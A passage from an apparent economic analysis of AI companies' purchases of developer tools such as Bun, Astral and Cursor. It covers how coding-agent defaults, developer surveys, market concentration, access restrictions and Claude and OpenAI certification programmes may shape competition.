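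Wen and Zhu (2019), in *Threat of platform-owner entry and complementor responses*, found a less favourable response when Google merely seemed likely to enter a market. Android developers put less work into the threatened apps and raised their prices, but put more work into new apps and apps that Google didn't threaten. This hurt customers of the threatened apps, although some of the abandoned work might only have duplicated existing apps.

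The broadest of these studies covers Apple's entry into 22 kinds of app between 2016 and 2021. *Sherlocking* (Leyden, 2026) compared them with the same kinds of app on Android and found that about 22% fewer new competitors appeared after Apple entered. The number of apps that left did not detectably increase. More of the existing apps began charging, even though Apple's own products were free. Many markets showed no effect.

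In Leyden's January draft, competitors' prices rose by $1.17 after Apple built a feature into its operating system, but by only $0.15 after it released a separate app. Building Codex into uv would be more like adding a built-in feature, because every uv user would receive Codex without having to look for it.

Other researchers disagree about which platform owner helps its developers. In *Effects of platforms' entry into own marketplace*, Jamison, Tęcza and Wang (2023) found that Apple's launches benefited outside developers, while Google's made little difference or slightly harmed them. Leyden cites evidence that Apple tends to enter markets where users are dissatisfied and existing products improve slowly, so some of the changes after it enters might have happened anyway.

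Apple's control over iPhone developers is much stronger than Anthropic's over the companies that build on Bun, because nobody can fork the iPhone's operating system. The effects of owning Bun should therefore be smaller. Leyden's results suggest that if Anthropic's ownership discouraged competitors, fewer new coding agents might appear even if all the existing ones survived.

### From search users to programmers

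None of these studies measured how often programmers keep the components a coding agent picks. Whether the results apply to programming depends on why people stay with a default, and programmers differ from search users in several relevant ways.

Expertise should weaken defaults, because the largest obstacle in the search experiment was that Google users underestimated Bing. Bing users, who already knew Google, seem to have learned little from trying it. Those paid to use Google for two weeks made 16% of their searches on it afterwards, compared with 18% for those who only had to choose a search engine, although each group had only about 30 people. A programmer who has used both Claude Code and Codex also knows the alternative already. But that knowledge becomes outdated when new models appear every few months, and even an expert hasn't tried every database or payment service.

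Company policy can override a default, as when managers have already signed with another supplier, but it can also extend one. If the manager of 500 programmers approves whatever came with the editor, that default applies to all of them, and they may not be allowed to change it. Turkey's experience shows how much can change when a company sets the default for its customers. Allcott and colleagues probably had few participants on employer-managed computers, and they note that they may have underestimated how hard it is to leave a default set by an institution.

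Switching costs make some programming defaults much stronger than a search default. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a database other than the agent's default would save the tennis club $5 a month. Before the agent writes any code, the programmer can choose that database by typing its name. Once the booking page is running, moving the data and rewriting the code might cost $600. The savings would take ten years to cover that, so she could be right to keep the default even if she notices the cheaper option. A search user who finds she prefers Bing has no such reason to keep using Google.

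An agent also makes choices that the programmer may never see. Suppose it selects 40 components for a project, 10 of which differ from what she would have picked. If she checks one choice in five and corrects every mismatch she finds, she will correct 2 on average and leave 8. She would not learn about the alternatives to those 8 by using the finished program, whereas a search user sees which engine supplied the results. An agent's choices could therefore last longer than an ordinary default, especially when a component works well enough that nobody investigates it.

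The share of programmers who never reconsider a default is unknown, and it can't be inferred from the 34% who never reconsider their search engine. Search users are choosing one familiar product, while a programmer might choose a database carefully but give no thought to the date library in the same project. A company could measure how defaults affect programmers by having its agent install one of two equally suitable libraries at random, then counting how many projects still used each one a month later. If the agent asked programmers to choose in some projects, the company could also tell whether they had kept a library because they preferred it or because they hadn't considered an alternative.

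The results on search engines apply most directly to a menu of AI models, such as Cursor's. Changing models there takes little effort, users learn about a model by trying it, and many may never open the menu. If SpaceX made Grok the default, some people would probably keep it because they liked it and others because they didn't think to switch. Programmers who already knew Claude well would be harder to win over. The effort of switching matters more for a runtime or database, where an agent's first choice could last for years even if the programmer later learns of something better.

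## Market shares and owners' conduct since the purchases

How much an owner can gain by steering programmers depends on how many of them already use its AI products and how easily they could use another company's. Claude Code leads other coding agents in most surveys from 2026, but the surveys also show that many programmers use several.

### Developer surveys

JetBrains, which sells code editors and AI tools, surveys programmers around the world every year. Its *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that 39% of professional developers used Claude Code at work between May and July, compared with 21% for GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant. Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, found higher figures for both tools. Copilot led in the small late-April survey reported in *Agents on a leash* (2026), but Claude Code was ahead in the much larger annual survey,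 summarized in *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026).

| Survey | Sample | Claude Code | Copilot | Codex | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JetBrains, May–July | More than 15,000 | 39% | 21% | 16% | 12% |
| Stack Overflow, April | 1,100 | 51% | 61% | 20% | 20% |
| Stack Overflow, annual | More than 30,000 | 66% | 59% | – | – |

The surveys differed in their respondents and questions. JetBrains measured use at work among professional developers, set quotas for each region and reweighted the answers, partly to correct for people's familiarity with its own products. Stack Overflow's April survey asked about the previous six months, and its annual percentages appear to cover only people who use coding agents. Stack Overflow (2026) received 30,903 responses to the annual survey, but only about 14,400 people answered its question on attitudes to AI. The respondents were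 volunteers, and Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) warns that they may not represent all developers because Stack Overflow recruits people mainly through its own website, blog and email list.

Many people use both leading products, Claude Code and Copilot. Their shares in the annual survey add up to 125%, so if both figures cover the same people, at least 25% of them use both. *AI Tooling for Software Engineers in 2026* (Gergely, 2026) surveyed 906 readers of the Pragmatic Engineer newsletter and found that most use two to four AI tools.

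About one in eight of those readers said they use their company's default model. This is direct evidence that some programmers follow defaults, but it doesn't show how many would otherwise have chosen another model. Readers of a newsletter about software engineering may also think about their tools more than most programmers do.

In the same survey, 75% of people at the smallest companies used Claude Code, but Copilot was ahead at large ones. Gergely attributes Copilot's lead there to Microsoft's skill at selling to big companies and bundling Copilot with its other products, and suggests that firms with slow approval processes hadn't yet cleared Claude Code. Both explanations concern which tools a company buys or approves, which an individual programmer's preference may not affect.

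Changes in market share don't closely follow the purchases. According to JetBrains, Claude Code rose from 18% in January to 39% in May–July, soon after Anthropic bought Bun. But Codex rose from 3% to 16% over the same months, mostly before OpenAI completed its purchase of Astral. Cursor fell from 18% to 12% before SpaceX owned it, with the largest drop in China. Copilot lost its lead even though Microsoft owns GitHub. It might have fallen further without GitHub, but GitHub didn't protect it from a product that programmers liked better.

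### Counting the agents' code

Signed commits in public code are another measure of market share. A commit is a set of changes saved to a project's history in Git, and some coding agents sign the commits they write. In *Agent or Human?*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 1,226 established open-source projects between June 2025 and August 2026. They found 169,761 signed agent commits, 6% of all commits. Claude Code wrote 141,034 of these, or 83%.

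That 83% is not a market share, partly because Horikawa and colleagues left out Codex, whose commits their method couldn't identify. Users of Claude Code and Cursor can also change or remove the signatures, so a commit without one may still contain an agent's work. The researchers couldn't reliably identify agents from their writing and code alone. At the rate at which agents' commits actually occur, only about a third of the commits their best detector flagged were from agents.

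Which coding agent ranks first can depend on whether researchers count commits or pull requests, which are proposals to add a set of changes to a project. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) searched more than 180 million code repositories. Claude Code was the largest agent by commits in their latest snapshot, while Codex was the largest in a separate count of pull requests and almost absent from the commits. In an earlier snapshot, a search for Claude Code's own account found only 28,154 of the 850,157 commits they identified by combining several methods.

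Commit counts also favor agents that save their work often. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) counts 7.8 million commits with Claude as a co-author, from 185,517 people over 13 months. That is an average of about 42 per person, so a small number of heavy users could raise the total substantially.

Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) also gives Claude Code an 83% share, based on 225.8 million commits and pull requests on public GitHub. This matches the figure from Horikawa and colleagues, but only weakly confirms it, because both counts depend heavily on Claude Code signing its work by default. Amplifying counts about 45 commits by Claude Code for each pull request it opened, compared with about 2 for Copilot. It warns that the units differ between agents, and that the total shows concentration but does not rank the agents on a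 like-for-like basis.

Some of the changes in Amplifying's figures are hard to believe. In August, Amplifying (2026) counted 22,843 pull requests a week from Google's agent Jules and 13,954 from Copilot's agent. By late November, the counts were 9 and 170. Two competing products are unlikely to have lost almost all their users at once. A change in how the agents mark their work, or in how Amplifying finds the marks, seems more likely, though Amplifying treats Copilot's fall as real.

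### An index of concentration

Economists often measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all the companies' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market split equally among ten companies scores 1,000. Squaring the shares gives larger companies extra weight.

JetBrains gives figures for three products besides those in the table: its own AI tools (9%), OpenCode (7%) and Google's Antigravity (6%). All seven add up to 110% because some people use more than one. Dividing each figure by 1.1 turns them into shares that add up to 100%:

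HHI = (39² + 21² + 16² + 12² + 9² + 7² + 6²) / 1.1² ≈ 2,089

The US government's 2023 merger guidelines classify a market as highly concentrated if its Herfindahl-Hirschman index is above 1,800, so this market would qualify. But that assumes the seven figures can be treated as if each developer had divided one vote among the products.

Suppose 100 programmers each do half their work with agent A and half with agent B. In another market, 50 programmers use only A and 50 use only B. Both markets have an HHI of 5,000, but if A gets worse, everyone in the first market can move the rest of their work to B the same day. In the second, A's users may have to learn a new product and ask their employer to pay for it. The index therefore makes switching look harder than it is when people already use several products.

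Counting users can also hide how much work developers do with the leading tool. A programmer who uses Claude Code all day and Copilot once a week counts equally as a user of each. JetBrains found that 31% of developers used Claude Code as their main AI coding tool. That is about four in five of all Claude Code users, so its share of the work may be larger than its share of users. The survey also counts agents and editors rather than the models inside them, so someone who runs Claude in Cursor counts as a Cursor user.

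The index is even less informative about most of the purchases. A merger of two coding agents would raise the HHI by twice the product of their shares, but Anthropic's purchase of Bun leaves it unchanged because Bun isn't a coding agent. The worry about Bun is that Anthropic might treat other agents worse, and only its conduct can show whether it does.

### Bun under Anthropic

Anthropic has so far kept its main promise about Bun, which remains open source under the MIT licence. heise's *AI company Anthropic acquires Bun* reported that the team planned to hire more engineers. By July 2026 Bun had more than 22 million monthly downloads, up from the 7 million or so that Anthropic cited when it announced the purchase. Download counts don't measure how many people use Bun, because an automated test system may download a fresh copy every time it runs, and coding agents have greatly increased the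 number of projects that need one.

The largest change was a complete rewrite in the programming language Rust. Bun's engineers had written most of it in Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory themselves when the program has finished with it. A program that uses memory after releasing it may crash, and one that never releases memory gradually uses more and more. Bun had many bugs of both kinds. Rust releases memory automatically in most cases, and its compiler, which translates code into a form a computer can run, rejects many of the mistakes that had caused the crashes.

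In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using Claude to translate 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days, starting on 4 May. He first spent about three hours with Claude on a guide to converting Zig patterns to Rust. Claude then worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory, and Sumner tried the method on 3 of the 1,448 files.

The first full run failed within minutes because the agents were undoing each other's changes. Sumner forbade the commands responsible and divided the work among 64 agents in four copies of the project. One agent translated each file, two more looked for mistakes, and another corrected them. The reviewers saw the new code without the first agent's reasoning and were told to assume it was wrong. None of the code worked at first. The agents fixed about 16,000 compiler errors and then worked through Bun's existing tests, which contain about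 a million checks. The tests were in TypeScript, a relative of JavaScript, so they could check the Rust version unchanged.

The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year and couldn't have fixed bugs or added features in that time, so the realistic alternative was to keep repairing the Zig version.

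Gergely's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* quotes Mitchell Hashimoto, a co-founder of HashiCorp, calling $165,000 "an incredible deal" for the rewrite, although he hadn't checked the figure. In May, Willison (2026) had quoted Hashimoto saying that programming languages no longer tie a project down as they used to. If Bun can leave Zig in two weeks, it can probably leave Rust as well. Products that depend on Bun can probably switch too. A company might now move its coding agent from Bun to Node.js far more cheaply than before, as long as it had good tests and could buy a capable model.

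The result for outside contributors was more mixed. Anyone could see the new code, but few volunteers could properly review more than a million added lines in less than two weeks. Those who knew only Zig would have to learn Rust to keep contributing. Sumner decided within days to adopt the rewrite, and that decision depended on one engineer and a model that most outsiders couldn't yet use. But the code is still open, so anyone who disagrees can fork the last Zig version and use Bun's tests to check further changes.

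This is good evidence that ownership changed the tool. Sumner had free use of a pre-release version of Anthropic's Fable 5, which an independent Bun might not have been able to get. Bun could have afforded the rewrite on its own, since it had raised $26 million before the sale and the work would have cost less than 1% of that at public prices. An independent Bun might have done the same work a few months later with a model on general sale.

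Claude Code also got the new version of Bun first. Sumner said that Claude Code had used the Rust version since 17 June and started 10% faster on Linux (Willison, 2026). On 19 July, Willison found Bun 1.4.0 in a copy of Claude Code, while the latest regular public release was still 1.3.14, from 12 May. Claude Code had therefore used the new version for at least 32 days without a regular public release.

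OpenCode also runs on Bun, so this delay affected a direct rival. Its developers could have used an early test build, though a company with paying customers might reasonably wait for the regular release. Claude Code's users, however, would have suffered first if the rewrite had failed. Companies normally try risky changes on their own products before releasing them widely, and Sumner wrote that "barely anyone noticed" this one. The episode shows that Claude Code has earlier access to Bun's improvements, but not that the wait made OpenCode worse or lost it users. Rivals might still fear foreclosure through Bun, but Anthropic hasn't been shown to have done it.

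### Astral's tools and Statsig

OpenAI has owned Astral only since about May 2026, so there has been less time to judge its conduct. Its most concrete change so far is to close pyx, the hosted package store. This hurts pyx's customers but gives Codex no obvious advantage over other agents, since pyx is closing for everyone.

Codex's cloud workspace comes with uv, Ruff, Bun and Node.js installed. Programmers who use Claude Code can install uv and Ruff just as freely. Astral's tools are tied to Codex in the sense that its users get them without asking, but the same is true of Bun, which OpenAI's main rival owns. It would be more worrying if uv began to install or recommend Codex, because many uv users have never chosen an OpenAI product.

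The sale of Astral has changed who controls uv and Ruff more than it has changed their licences. OpenAI now employs the people who decide what goes into the official releases. A rival can submit a change it needs, but those employees can reject it. Astral discusses bugs in public, so researchers could compare how quickly it answers reports involving Claude Code and reports involving Codex. They would also need reports from before the sale, because one agent may cause harder bugs regardless of who owns Astral.

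When OpenAI bought Statsig, Statsig's customers included at least one of OpenAI's direct rivals. Anthropic's 2025 documentation for Claude Code named Statsig as the service that logged the agent's reliability and usage patterns. OpenAI promised to keep serving Statsig's customers, which would include rivals unless it made exceptions.

A rival may leave even if OpenAI keeps that promise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that moving to another service would cost the rival $200,000, and that it sees a 2% chance of OpenAI learning about a new product early, which would cost it $20 million. The expected loss from staying is $400,000, so the rival should move. The sale would then have cost it $200,000 even though OpenAI had not refused service or looked at anybody's data. The move would be evidence that the rival distrusted OpenAI, but people could easily mistake it for evidence of foreclosure.

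### Windsurf and Claude

The clearest documented case of an AI company cutting off a developer tool involves Windsurf, a code editor similar to Cursor that offered Claude alongside other models. In spring 2025, news reports said that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion, though the purchase never took place. In early June, Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, announced that Anthropic had given it less than five days' notice before ending nearly all of its direct access to the Claude 3 models. Windsurf had to find other suppliers of the same models quickly, and some of its users had to connect their own Anthropic accounts.

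At a TechCrunch event that week, Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan gave two reasons for restricting Windsurf's access to Claude. He said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI, and that Anthropic was short of computing capacity and wanted to keep it for customers who would stay. OpenAI's deal to buy Windsurf collapsed in July, and Claude returned to Windsurf when Cognition, the maker of the agent Devin, bought what remained of the company. Nothing suggests that Anthropic's computing shortage had ended in those few weeks, so the prospect of OpenAI's ownership was probably the main reason. Competition alone was not enough to make Anthropic withhold Claude, because Devin also competes with Claude Code.

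Anthropic controlled an AI model that many of Windsurf's users wanted, and made it harder to get when a rival seemed likely to buy Windsurf. This is foreclosure by the owner of a model, since Anthropic owned neither Windsurf nor any tool that Windsurf needed. An AI company that buys a popular editor may thus leave the editor's users with fewer models to choose from, even if it removes none itself, because other model makers may withdraw theirs.

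When Anthropic withdrew its model, Windsurf's users lost convenient access to a model they liked, and Anthropic lost sales to anyone who then tried a rival's. If OpenAI had completed the purchase, the withdrawal would have reduced competition for OpenAI's own models in the editor, an outcome people usually fear the owner will arrange itself.

### Cursor under SpaceX

Claude and Google's Gemini were still available in Cursor, by then renamed Grok Build, in early December, almost four months after its sale to SpaceX. It is less certain whether OpenAI still supplies its models. Anthropic might have been expected to withdraw Claude, because SpaceX sells Grok, a direct rival of Claude and ChatGPT, and the Windsurf case had set a precedent.

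Anthropic had more to lose this time. In JetBrains' survey, 12% of professional developers used Cursor at work, so a withdrawal would have affected many potential customers. If either xAI or Anthropic started a dispute over Cursor, it could also put at risk the data-centre deal between them that Willison wrote about in May.

SpaceX has changed which models Cursor promotes. The "Models" menu on Cursor's website lists only SpaceX's Grok and Cursor's own Composer, although the product offers others. Cursor was already promoting Composer before the purchase, so SpaceX added a second in-house model to an existing policy. The editor's new name promotes Grok more strongly, because every user now sees the model's name each time they open the editor.

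None of this establishes which model the editor selects by default for a new user. That default matters more than the website because some people never change it. SpaceX could show restraint by asking new users to choose a model or by publishing how it picks the default. A list of available models can't show this, because the editor can offer every model and still favour one.

A favourable default would steer users but not foreclose rivals, unless SpaceX also made Claude work worse in the editor or added a surcharge not explained by its cost.

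### Claude subscriptions in other companies' agents

Anthropic's most disputed conduct since buying Bun concerns how people pay for Claude. Developers can pay according to how much text the model processes, or buy a subscription with a fixed monthly price and a usage limit. A subscription is usually much cheaper for heavy users. Some independent agents, including OpenCode, let people log in with a Claude subscription by identifying themselves to Anthropic's servers as Claude Code.

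Anthropic blocked this in January 2026. Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on Claude Code, said the practice broke Anthropic's terms and caused unusual traffic, and that the other programs didn't send back the data Anthropic needed to diagnose problems. In April Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, announced that subscriptions would no longer cover other companies' tools such as OpenClaw, an agent that can work for long periods with little supervision. People could still use Claude in those tools if they paid extra. Cherny said Anthropic hadn't designed its subscriptions for such heavy use and had to manage its limited capacity.

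In an invented example, a programmer pays $100 a month for a subscription and does work that would cost $400 at the pay-per-use price. The subscription covers that work in Claude Code, but in OpenCode the programmer would pay the full $400 for the same work with the same model. OpenCode would have to be worth $300 a month more to that programmer than Claude Code. It is already free, so it can't cut its own price to make up the difference.

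Cost is a believable reason for the rule, but it doesn't alone explain why the rule depended on which program a customer used. A fixed price works only if most people use less than the limit, and an agent that runs all night uses far more than a person who types questions. GitHub Copilot had also announced new usage charges on top of its subscriptions by late May, as Stack Overflow noted. But Anthropic could have set one limit for everybody and let subscribers use it in any agent. A better argument for a separate rule is that a badly designed agent may use more computing for the same work, though Anthropic could have addressed that by publishing an efficiency standard and admitting every agent that met it.

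This counts as documented foreclosure in the sense that Anthropic made an important input more expensive for users of rival agents. The effect on competition was limited. JetBrains found that several months after the January block, 7% of professional developers were using OpenCode at work and 42% had heard of it. OpenCode can also run other companies' models. OpenAI has been more open, letting people use a ChatGPT subscription to run Codex inside JetBrains' editors.

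Anthropic owned Bun throughout, but the measures that affected OpenCode's users relied on Anthropic's control of Claude, so it could have taken all of them without buying Bun.

### The Model Context Protocol

Anthropic has also given up control of a standard that is useful to its rivals. In November 2024 it released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a set of rules that lets AI programs connect to outside services such as calendars, databases and code hosts. Without a common standard, connecting 5 coding agents to 20 services could take 100 separate pieces of software. With one, it takes 25, because each agent and each service only has to support the standard once.

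In December 2025, a week after it announced the purchase of Bun, Anthropic gave MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation. OpenAI and the payments company Block co-founded it with Anthropic, and OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a standard format for the instruction file that a coding agent reads at the start of a project. The foundation's board controls its budget and membership, while MCP's maintainers continue to make the technical decisions.

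This makes it easier to leave Claude. If the tennis club connects its booking system to Claude Code through MCP, it can keep the connection when it moves to Codex. Anthropic also benefits, because a service is more likely to support a standard that works with every major agent. A company with the leading product can accept easier switching because it expects more people to arrive than to leave.

A foundation can keep a protocol's rules neutral, but it can't make a company sell its model on equal terms. Anthropic blocked the use of Claude subscriptions in OpenCode a month after it gave MCP to a foundation, though OpenCode could still use MCP. Anthropic kept Bun. Moving it to a foundation would give companies such as OpenCode's developer a say in its releases and remove most of the reason to fear that Anthropic will use the runtime to shut out competitors, but it wouldn't change the price of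 running Claude in OpenCode.

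## Credentials, recruitment and the choice of AI agents for work

Many businesses choose AI products on the advice of consultancies or their own programmers. Anthropic and OpenAI train and test both groups, and they reward consultancies whose staff earn credentials. OpenAI also planned a website to match workers with AI skills to employers. These programmes could influence which products businesses adopt and whom they hire, whether or not Anthropic and OpenAI own any developer tools.

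### Anthropic's exams and partner tiers

In March 2026 Anthropic launched the Claude Partner Network for firms that help other businesses use Claude. Membership is free, and only member firms' employees can take the exams. By summer there were four credentials, which Anthropic's *Four role-based certifications for the people who put Claude to work* describes:

| Credential | Intended for | Exam price |
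|---|---|---|
| Associate: Foundations | Anyone working on Claude projects | $99 |
| Developer: Foundations | Engineers who build applications with Claude | $125 |
| Architect: Foundations | People who design and build agent systems | $125 |
| Architect: Professional | Architects of systems for large businesses | $175 |

According to Anthropic's guidance for candidates, a consultant registers with a work email address, pays, and books an exam with the education company Pearson. Pearson checks the consultant's identity and supervises the exam online or at a test centre. The consultant has two hours to answer multiple-choice questions without notes or AI assistance, and needs at least 720 on a scale from 100 to 1,000 to pass. Those who pass get a digital badge that lasts 12 months and can renew it with a free, unsupervised assessment. They keep the credential if they move to another member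 firm.

Certified staff also help their employer rise through the network's three tiers. Anthropic's *Introducing the Services Track and Partner Hub of the Claude Partner Network* (2026) gives the minimum requirements:

| Tier | Active certified people | Customers using Claude in production | Public customer endorsements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Preferred | 100 | 15 | 3 |
| Global Premier | 1,000 | 100, in at least three regions | 15 |

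A certified person counts as active only if they have used Claude in the past 90 days. Anthropic promotes firms in January and July, with an extra review in October 2026. It demotes them only at the end of the year, after 90 days' notice. A public directory shows each firm's tier, certified staff, customers and endorsements.

A supervised exam is better evidence of knowledge than a record of attending a course, but a multiple-choice exam can't show whether someone could repair a failing system in a client's office. Customer endorsements are also limited evidence, because a firm can choose its happiest customers to give them.

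### How many people have credentials

More than 10,000 consultants had a Claude credential by early June 2026, and more than 36,000 by the July announcement. In late August, CRN's *Anthropic Hits 85,000 Certifications, Eyes Partner Training Expansion* reported about 85,000 certifications at nearly 2,000 firms. Some people had more than one, so about 75,000 consultants were certified, compared with July's 36,000. Part of the increase may be because firms in the top tier could take the exams free until 31 August.

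Ten of the largest firms have pledged a total of about 200,000. Accenture pledged 50,000 and PwC 30,000. Capgemini, DXC and UST pledged 20,000 each, Deloitte and KPMG 15,000 each, and Cognizant, Infosys and TCS 10,000 each. The total is approximate because DXC pledged a number of certifications and most of the others pledged a number of people. Anthropic's announcement gives no deadline for any of these pledges.

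Even if all 75,000 certified consultants had worked for those ten firms, the firms would have reached less than 40% of their combined target. At most 75 firms could have had the 1,000 certified people that the top tier requires.

### What 1,000 credentials cost

Firms at the entry level pay the full exam price, and firms in the three higher tiers normally pay half. At half price, 1,000 developer exams cost $62,500. Staff time costs much more, because each exam takes about 2 hours and 15 minutes, including check-in, and consultants also need time to study. *Official Exam Details*, an outside guide to the basic architect exam, lists at least six months' experience with Claude as recommended. Consultants can get that experience during paid work, so the estimates below include only study and the exam. The study times and hourly costs are invented.

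| Case | Study time per person | Cost of an hour | Staff time | Exam fees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 hours | $50 | $362,500 | $62,500 | $425,000 |
| Middle | 20 hours | $100 | $2,225,000 | $62,500 | $2,287,500 |
| High | 40 hours | $150 | $6,337,500 | $62,500 | $6,400,000 |

In the middle case, each credential costs about $2,300, of which exam fees are less than 3%. Free exams therefore save a firm little unless its staff need almost no study. Keeping the credentials is much cheaper than earning them, because renewal is free if done on time.

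### How credentials could affect advice

A consultancy that has already spent $2.3 million on Claude training can staff its next project more cheaply with Claude than with Codex, although recommending Claude to a client who needs something else won't recover the money. If a project needs 20 people and the firm has plenty of staff who know Claude but none who know Codex, training 20 of them in Codex at the same cost per person would cost about $46,000. If the client would pay the same for either product, the firm earns more by recommending Claude, even if Codex is slightly better for the client.

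The tier thresholds also give firms just below them an extra incentive to add Claude customers. A firm with 99 could reach the top tier by adding one more, so it has much more to gain from another customer than a firm with 130. Because the directory is public, a client can check whether its adviser is just short of a threshold.

The 90-day rule also gives managers a reason to keep their staff on Claude. If a firm has 1,010 active certified people and 20 of them switch entirely to Codex, its count falls below 1,000 three months later. The effect may be weak, since someone who prefers Codex could still use Claude occasionally.

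Anthropic says a firm's tier measures the practice it has built, and it rewards firms separately for sending it new business. This removes only part of the conflict of interest, because every client a firm moves to Claude still counts toward the 100 customers the firm needs.

Familiarity could influence a consultancy's advice even if nobody there thinks about tiers. Bain & Company has given Claude to all 19,000 of its employees. In Anthropic's *Bain & Company joins the Claude Partner Network* (2026), the two companies describe this rollout as a reference point for Bain's advice to clients. A consultant who has seen Claude work well at Bain may sincerely recommend it without having tried a rival as thoroughly.

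Large consultancies can limit these effects by working with several AI companies. Accenture, for example, belongs to both Anthropic's and OpenAI's networks. Tony Olzak, chief technology officer of the consultancy Trace3, told CRN that firms like his stand out partly because they combine products from many suppliers. A consultancy in both networks has less reason to prefer Claude to Codex, but it may still overlook an open-weight model whose developer offers no training money or customer referrals.

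### Evidence on hiring

Anthropic says that firms in its network are prioritizing certification when they hire. In its announcement, it quotes one of its own executives and one from Pearson but names no firm with such a hiring policy. The firms' pledges mostly concern existing staff. Ascendion, for example, plans to certify its entire engineering team of 8,000. Bain's announcement with Anthropic describes employee training and doesn't mention recruitment.

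The eligibility rule also limits the credential's importance in hiring. A new graduate or a programmer at a bank can't take the exam unless their employer belongs to the network, so a consultancy that required the credential would have to recruit mainly from other member firms. It could more easily hire a good programmer and pay for the exam afterwards. If that costs about $2,300, the credential shouldn't add much more than that to an applicant's value, unless it reveals an ability that the employer can't easily test.

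Workers seem to want the credential. Steve Corfield, who runs Anthropic's partnerships, told CRN that an event in Bengaluru intended to certify 5,000 people had a waiting list of 29,000. That suggests people expect the credential to help their careers, although some may have joined the list because their employers asked them to. Workers can also influence employers. Olzak said Trace3 became an Anthropic partner partly because its employees already liked Claude.

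### OpenAI's courses and partner network

OpenAI first planned certifications for the general workforce. In September 2025 Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's head of applications, promised in *Expanding economic opportunity with AI* that the company would certify 10 million Americans by 2030 (Simo, 2025). She wrote that most of the companies OpenAI talked to wanted employees who could use "our tools". In December OpenAI launched a course called AI Foundations inside ChatGPT, initially through trials with employers such as Walmart and John Deere (OpenAI, 2025). ChatGPT is the tutor, and learners practise in the same product they may later use at work.

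OpenAI has since added courses for programmers. *OpenAI Academy Adds Four Role-Based Learning Paths* (Blake, 2026) describes free training for anyone with a ChatGPT account, including a path for people who work with Codex or build products on OpenAI's models. Learners who score at least 80% on every assessment in a path earn a certificate. Blake expects people trained on OpenAI's products to be more likely to choose its paid services, but says the certificate's value to employers with no ties to OpenAI is unproven.

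OpenAI opened a separate programme for consultancies, the OpenAI Partner Network, in June 2026. Haranas (2026), in *OpenAI's New Partner Network*, reports that it has three tiers (Select, Advanced and Elite) and that OpenAI is initially investing $150 million. To move up, firms need at least one specialization in an area such as Codex, cybersecurity or AI agents, so a firm can advance without specializing in Codex. Anthropic has published its minimum numbers, but OpenAI described its criteria in general terms, including sales performance, technical skill and experience of installing its products.

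OpenAI also aimed to have 300,000 certified consultants by the end of 2026. Starting from zero in mid-June, it would have needed to certify about 10,700 a week. That is roughly twice the pace of Anthropic's programme, which added about 65,000 in the 12 weeks from early June to late August, or about 5,400 a week.

### The OpenAI Jobs Platform

Simo also announced the OpenAI Jobs Platform, which would use AI to match employers with workers who have AI skills. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Plans Jobs Platform, Certification Program for AI Roles* (2025) reported that OpenAI planned to launch it in 2026, and Fortune (2025) cited a spokesperson who said it could be ready by mid-year.

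OpenAI appears to have missed that date. In December 2025 it still called the platform "upcoming" and named the freelance marketplace Upwork as a new partner in the wider effort. There was no sign of a launch by early December 2026, although OpenAI and Upwork had published *Work at the Frontier*, a study of demand for freelance work, in November.

If the platform does open, its ranking of candidates will matter more than the certificates alone. Suppose two equally good programmers apply for a job, one with an OpenAI certificate and one with a Claude credential. Ranking the OpenAI-certified programmer first could affect who gets an interview if the employer sees only the top few candidates. It could also encourage other programmers to take OpenAI's course. An established job site such as Indeed, which is working with OpenAI on its training plans, could have the same effect if it gave OpenAI's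 certificates extra weight.

### Sales programmes and older credentials

The credential programmes don't depend on the developer tools that Anthropic and OpenAI have bought. Anthropic's exams test people on Claude, and its tiers count customers who use Claude. It could run both even if somebody else owned Bun. OpenAI announced its certifications and jobs platform six months before it announced the Astral deal, and it built Codex itself.

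Partner tiers are also an ordinary way to sell business software. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, has Select, Advanced and Premier tiers for firms that provide services based on its products. AWS charges $300 for its professional exams. Cisco, which makes networking equipment, charges $400 for its main professional exams and $80 for some sales exams aimed at its partners. Claude's exams cost $99 to $175, more than those Cisco sales exams but less than either company's professional exams. But anyone can take the professional exams at AWS and Cisco, so an employer can ask for those credentials without limiting its search to people at partner firms.

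Novell's experience suggests that a certified workforce can't protect a product for long. In the early 1990s Novell led the market for software that connected office computers, and many network engineers had its certificates. Microsoft's Windows NT overtook it anyway, and engineers retrained for Microsoft's exams. The certificates may have delayed the change, since retraining costs money. Switching from Claude to Codex probably takes less retraining than switching between those network systems did, because programmers instruct both agents in ordinary language.

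OpenAI says that workers with AI skills earn about 50% more than those without them, but the skills may not be the cause, because people who learn them may already have better-paid jobs. The same problem affects any pay comparison between engineers with and without a Cisco or Microsoft certificate.

Anthropic's pass mark offers a way around this problem. People who score 715 and 725 on their first attempt are probably almost equally able, but only those with 725 pass. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 33% of people just above the pass mark move to a better-paid job within a year, compared with 30% of those just below it. Some who fail will pass on a later attempt. If 60% of them do, the two groups differ by only 40 percentage points in how many hold the credential, and its estimated effect is:

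(33 − 30) / 0.40 = 7.5 percentage points

Researchers could also check whether people who scored just above the pass mark of 720 later used Claude more than people who scored just below it. They would need Pearson's scores, the candidates' later job records, and enough people near the pass mark to detect a difference of a few points.

### Product names in job adverts

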